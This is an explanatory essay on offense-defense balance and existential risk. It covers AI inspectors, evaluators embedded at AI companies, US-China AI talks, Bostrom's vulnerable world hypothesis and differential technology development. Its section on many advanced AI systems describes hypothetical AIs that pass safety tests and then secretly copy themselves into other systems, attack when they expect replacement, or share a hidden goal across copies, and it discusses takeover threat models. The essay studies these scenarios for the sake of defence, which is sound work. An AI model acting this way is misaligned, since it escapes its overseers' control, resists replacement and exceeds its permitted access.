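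Inspectors might also learn secrets that their state could use in an attack, the problem Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI system as the inspector, which could read a developer's code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. Both states would have to trust that the system was competent and that nobody had tampered with it, and it could check only the computers they showed it.

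### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some AI companies have started giving outsiders more access without waiting for a treaty. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the six METR researchers have company computers, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk evaluators. Anthropic staff can share almost anything with them except customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built.

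Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand that METR remove information in a few narrow categories. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Infobae reports that other evaluators have less freedom. Those at the lowest of three levels, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement did not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He hoped that OpenAI would use this first phase to build towards that access.

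Evaluators with this kind of access could help outsiders learn sooner that a company has developed a dangerous capability. METR might notice a model months before its release, while Anthropic is using it internally. But METR might not learn about a new design that made the model much more efficient, because Anthropic withholds those details. Evaluators also see only the companies that invite them, so they offer no protection against a covert state project.

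### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed to talk about AI but not to inspect each other. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying they held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on 26 September that they had agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

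Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if AI agents from one country accidentally broke into the other's infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The first country's government could use it to explain that it had not ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would respond on each side. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, who considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

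Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Such a promise is very hard to check, because an outsider who sees a drone strike cannot tell whether a person approved it.

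The Taiwanese news outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the China-US AI dialogue would be on 27 November. Under the September agreement, the incident channel would carry messages about events that at least one government already knew about. A government that wanted to keep an AI project secret would have no reason to mention it there.

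## What the balance implies for existential risk

A company that faces 1,000 attempted break-ins a year and stops 99.9 per cent of them should expect one to succeed each year on average, and can then restore its files from backups. If a single successful attack would kill everyone, the same number of attempts and the same defence would give humanity a 37 per cent chance of surviving the first year and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten years.

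An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Defenders have usually caught up with new weapons, but only because enough of them survived the first attacks to learn. Existential risk depends on the chance that at least one attack succeeds before the danger ends, and that chance can be high even when the balance favours defence on average.

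### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Balls cannot be put back, because a technology cannot be uninvented.

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. A government that learned of this first might ban nuclear physics, but the ban would make people curious, and scientists abroad would discover the same method. The government might confiscate glass, but pieces would lie around for years. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom thinks this was luck, because nobody knew beforehand that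 bombs would require such materials.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
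- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That would be worse than both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined, but people could recover from it, so the hypothesis could be true without any existential risk. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

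He distinguishes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs from household materials | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by using an enormously destructive capability | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | An authority that can restrain states |
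| 2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight harm | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Regulation that every state enforces |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its users overlook | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter | More caution before the first use |

Type 0 could arise from a miscalculation like one made in 1954. American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed one form of lithium would not contribute. Type 2a depends on first-strike advantage, so it could occur even where attacks are very expensive.

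A Type 1 vulnerability depends on how destructive an attack is as well as how easy it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities might survive. If the same team could use the same time and resources to make a germ that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

### A million independent actors

Suppose a million people or groups each have a one-in-a-million chance a year of causing a catastrophe that nobody can stop. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is

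1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

To bring the risk below 1 per cent a century, each actor's chance would have to be no more than about one in ten billion a year. Other changes have the following effects:

| Change to the example | Chance in a year | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| Deterrence prevents nine-tenths of attempts | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Defences stop 99% of attempts | 1% | 63% |
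| Three independent defences each stop 90% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| The actors form 1,000 groups, and everyone in a group acts together | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| All million act together or not at all | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

Correlation between the actors reduces the risk in the last two rows because it bunches the attempts. The average is still one attempt a year, but the attempts are concentrated in a few years, and each extra attempt in the same year adds less risk because extinction can happen only once. This holds only if correlation leaves each actor's own chance of attacking unchanged. A war could raise that chance for everyone, and a thousand simultaneous attacks could also overwhelm a defence that would have stopped them one at a time.

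Deterrence doesn't work on people who don't mind dying. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If they account for a tenth of the original risk, even perfect deterrence of everybody else leaves the 9.5 per cent risk shown in the second row.

Layers of defence multiply their effect only if they fail independently. If the same method of attack can get through three layers, they protect little better than a single layer would.

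Persuasion and mental health care might reduce the number of people who want to cause a catastrophe, but Bostrom expects this to reduce the risk much less than proportionately. Suppose it could take anywhere from one to a million willing attackers to devastate civilisation with a new technology, with each tenfold range equally likely. If there are 1,000 such people, there is a 50 per cent chance that they are enough. Halving their number to 500 reduces that chance only to 45 per cent.

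The 63 per cent figure is also conditional on the technology existing. If there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone will ever invent it, the total risk cannot exceed 10 per cent, regardless of the number of actors or the length of time. Much of the disagreement about Bostrom's hypothesis concerns the probability of invention, which cannot be derived from calculations about actors.

### Surveillance and global governance

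Bostrom argues that only two changes would protect against vulnerabilities in general. States would need to intercept almost anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, and some global authority would need to make states cooperate on the most serious matters. Protecting against a germ that could kill billions would require both, because a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others.

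He illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. AI would watch the recordings and alert a human officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that monitoring the whole world, at 140 dollars a person per year, would cost less than 1 per cent of its output. Under the hypothesis, the global authority need not be democratic, and one superpower with a decisive strategic advantage would be enough.

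These systems would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building them in advance and leaving them mostly unused. He stresses that he has not weighed all the arguments and is not giving a final verdict.

Someone could use such a surveillance system to rule permanently, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Suppose the risk from new technology is 10 per cent a century, and surveillance would remove nine-tenths of it but add a 5 per cent risk of permanent tyranny. The total risk would fall from 10 to about 6 per cent, but if the original risk were only 2 per cent, the total would rise to about 5. Bostrom suggests limiting abuse by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates, but nobody has shown that this would restrain a government that controlled all of them.

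In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković adds that repression may create the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards kill her father. If surveillance stopped 90 per cent of attackers but made ten times as many people want to attack, as many would get through as before. Ćirković uses the novel only as a scenario, and it is not evidence of the effect's size.

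He would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that governments know which lines of research to avoid. This would direct effort better than watching everyone, but a map of the worst weapons would also help anyone who wanted to build them.

The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the danger is growing. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worries that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy, as it does in law. His point about data is a good reply to people who say the world is already becoming more vulnerable. It is weaker against Bostrom, whose hypothetical bomb made from glass and a battery would have come without any trend. But the mere possibility of such a weapon is a poor reason to accept the certain harms of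 universal surveillance. Bostrom himself suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

### Many advanced AI systems

Advanced AI could increase the number of actors by giving more people dangerous abilities, or by becoming an actor itself if it has harmful goals. People who use the same model still have their own motives, but copies of a model with the same hidden goal are closer to a single actor, because whatever prompts one copy to attack may prompt the others. Defensive systems built on that model might then fail at the same time, or join the attack.

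Some people expect AI systems in many hands to keep one another in check. If most of them work for defenders, they could together find software flaws, detect new germs and repair damage faster than one hostile system could cause it. A forum post by otto.barten and Martin (2025), *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, examines whether this would work against an AI capable of taking over the world. (They acknowledge that AI helped to write it.)

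They recommend several imperfect layers of protection, so that one layer catches what another misses. But under what they call the single domain theorem, the whole defence fails if offence wins in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover.

An attacker has to get through every layer in a domain but can choose which domain to attack. Suppose the defences in four of five domains stop 99.9 per cent of attacks and those in the fifth stop half. The average across the domains is about 90 per cent, but an attacker who knows which domain is weak succeeds half the time.

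The theorem is true almost by definition, so the argument depends on whether any single domain is sufficient. Otto.barten and Martin suggest that an extremely deadly biological weapon might be, but that depends on what the attacker wants. An AI that still needed people to run power stations and make chips could not take over by killing them, but that would not stop a person or an AI that only wanted destruction.

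They judge that attackers today have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security. They are unsure about mass persuasion, and they think the balance for physical attacks depends on the circumstances. They call these estimates speculative.

A defender's AI would also have to obey the law. An AI working for the police could act only in its own country and only after a crime, while a hostile AI could hack computers, steal money and blackmail people anywhere. But defenders can openly raise money, hire staff and call on the authorities. The legal limits matter more if the attacker can win before defenders can use those resources.

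In one example, a logistics AI passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself into other companies' systems. Security software detects strange traffic, a separate monitoring system detects the extra computing the AI uses, and a crisis centre connects the two warnings. These layers of defence work because the AI moves slowly and leaves traces. In another scenario, an AI expects its developer to replace it and attacks at once, even though it will probably fail. Defenders would get much less warning but face a weaker opponent.

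Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, treat society as a whole as the defender. They hold that whether AI favours attack or defence depends on factors such as who can use a model, how easily they can modify it and what safeguards it has. Still, they think attackers often have the advantage, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. People with little access to AI or understanding of it may be unable to use it for defence.

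Deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) are a main example of a technology that favours attackers. They are cheap to make and hard to counter, but society can survive many of them. An advantage for attackers in this sense is therefore weak evidence of whether a single attack could destroy society.

The hopeful view holds only if defenders survive long enough to respond and have good protection in every domain where one successful attack would be irreversible. The pessimistic view holds if a single attacker could realistically obtain even one weapon that would do irreversible harm and that no existing defence would stop. A biological weapon is the most plausible candidate. If such a weapon is possible, air filters in buildings and respirators for essential workers matter more than additional defensive AI systems, because software cannot supply either on the day of an attack.

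Seth Herd, commenting on the post, argued that such defences might work against roughly human-level AI but not against systems that could invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He considers them a stopgap that would improve safety for months to years, which might still be crucial.

### Developing defences first

If a dangerous technology is coming anyway, it helps to have a defence ready first. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose in *Differential technology development* that funders and regulators delay technologies that increase a risk and speed up those that reduce it. Suppose a weapon creates a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year until a defence arrives. Shortening that period from 20 years to 5 reduces the total risk from 18 to 5 per cent, even though both technologies still appear.

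There are three kinds of risk-reducing technology, and Sandberg gives examples of each in *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, such as electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, reduce the harm without changing the dangerous technology. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, such as solar power in place of coal.

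Sandberg thinks speeding up good technologies is often easier than banning bad ones. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities or when few people want it, and none of those he reviewed was fully effective. Protective research benefits from having many potential funders. If ten independent funders each have a 20 per cent chance of recognising a valuable project, the chance that at least one funds it is 89 per cent.

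It is hard to know which technologies are protective. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, but American engineers used it to design stealth aircraft. Sandberg expects prediction to work best when a technology acts directly on the problem. One example is encryption that quantum computers could not break, which researchers are developing before such computers exist.

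Bostrom supports developing protective technologies before destructive ones, but points out that this only delays the danger if protection remains harder than destruction once both technologies are mature.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up defence without giving more power to central authorities. He calls this d/acc, for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that free societies do best when defence is easy, and that when it is hard, a period of war is likely, followed by rule by the strongest. He and Bostrom both fear a world in which attack is easy, but Bostrom considers central control as the remedy, whereas Buterin wants to make such control unnecessary.

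Buterin's approach works well for cheap protection that people can adopt themselves, such as encryption or air filters. It is weaker where everyone's safety depends on the least careful person. He seems to accept some central measures for AI. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025), his essay proposes legal liability and a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. If the computing needed for a given model keeps halving every nine months, better methods would make up for a 90 per cent cut in about 30 months and a 99 per cent cut in five years. Research would probably slow too, so the delay could be longer.

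Both proposals have had some influence, though it is hard to say how much they have reduced risk. 80,000 Hours reported that Entrepreneur First, which helps people found technology companies, had launched a programme inspired by Buterin's ideas. In 2026 Project Glasswing applied the same principle to software. Progress on biological defence has been less encouraging. The 100 Days Mission, for example, missed its target.

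### Restricting publication and model weights

Defenders could also gain time if researchers withheld dangerous results. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find. They said that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

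*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) replies that these arguments work for software because a patch is often quick to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users over the internet. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine. The paper concludes that openness probably does less for security in AI than in software.

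Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Suppose 100 groups could develop a weapon unaided and another 900 could do so only from a published method. Publishing the method then multiplies the number of possible attackers by ten. If each group is equally dangerous, defenders would have to stop nine-tenths of the attacks that would have got past their earlier defences to keep the risk the same.

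Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should ask what rule they want the whole field to follow, rather than argue, as they often do, that holding back is pointless because somebody else will soon publish. They add that researchers can publish an idea without the code, or the code without the trained weights, and can give defensive tools a head start. Their analysis covers only security. Openness also has scientific and economic benefits that could outweigh a loss of security, though they would have to be enormous to outweigh an existential risk.

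By 2026, withholding a model's weights gave defenders a few months at most to prepare, because the leading open models were only months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. A few months may be enough to patch a browser but not to protect a population against a new pathogen. The case for withholding weights is therefore strongest for models that can help design such a pathogen, especially since a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them.

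### When defensive technology creates danger

Defensive knowledge can help attackers directly. Shevlane and Dafoe note that publishing the design of a detection system may show people how to avoid it. Among great powers, even a defence that works perfectly can be dangerous, because a rival that relies on retaliation for its safety might attack before a missile shield was ready.

Bostrom gives the example of hardened missile silos. A state could build enough of them to be sure of retaliating after an attack, but an arsenal that large might also let it destroy the other side's weapons in a first strike. He recommends better technology for finding secret weapons programmes, but also warns that advances in sensors, drones and AI threaten nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. Some of the same sensors could both expose secret programmes and weaken deterrence.

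Supporters of differential development can reply that this is a reason to choose defences carefully. Missile shields and submarine tracking threaten another state's deterrent, but air filters, software patches and disease monitoring protect people without making it less reliable. Sandbrink and colleagues also present their approach as one consideration among several, not a substitute for wider governance.

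Even harmless-looking defences could also support an attack if only one side has them. A state that secretly vaccinated its population against a germ could release that germ with much less danger to itself. Sharing the vaccine would remove this advantage and reassure rivals. A detection system is harder to share, because a rival that knows exactly how it works may also learn how to evade it.
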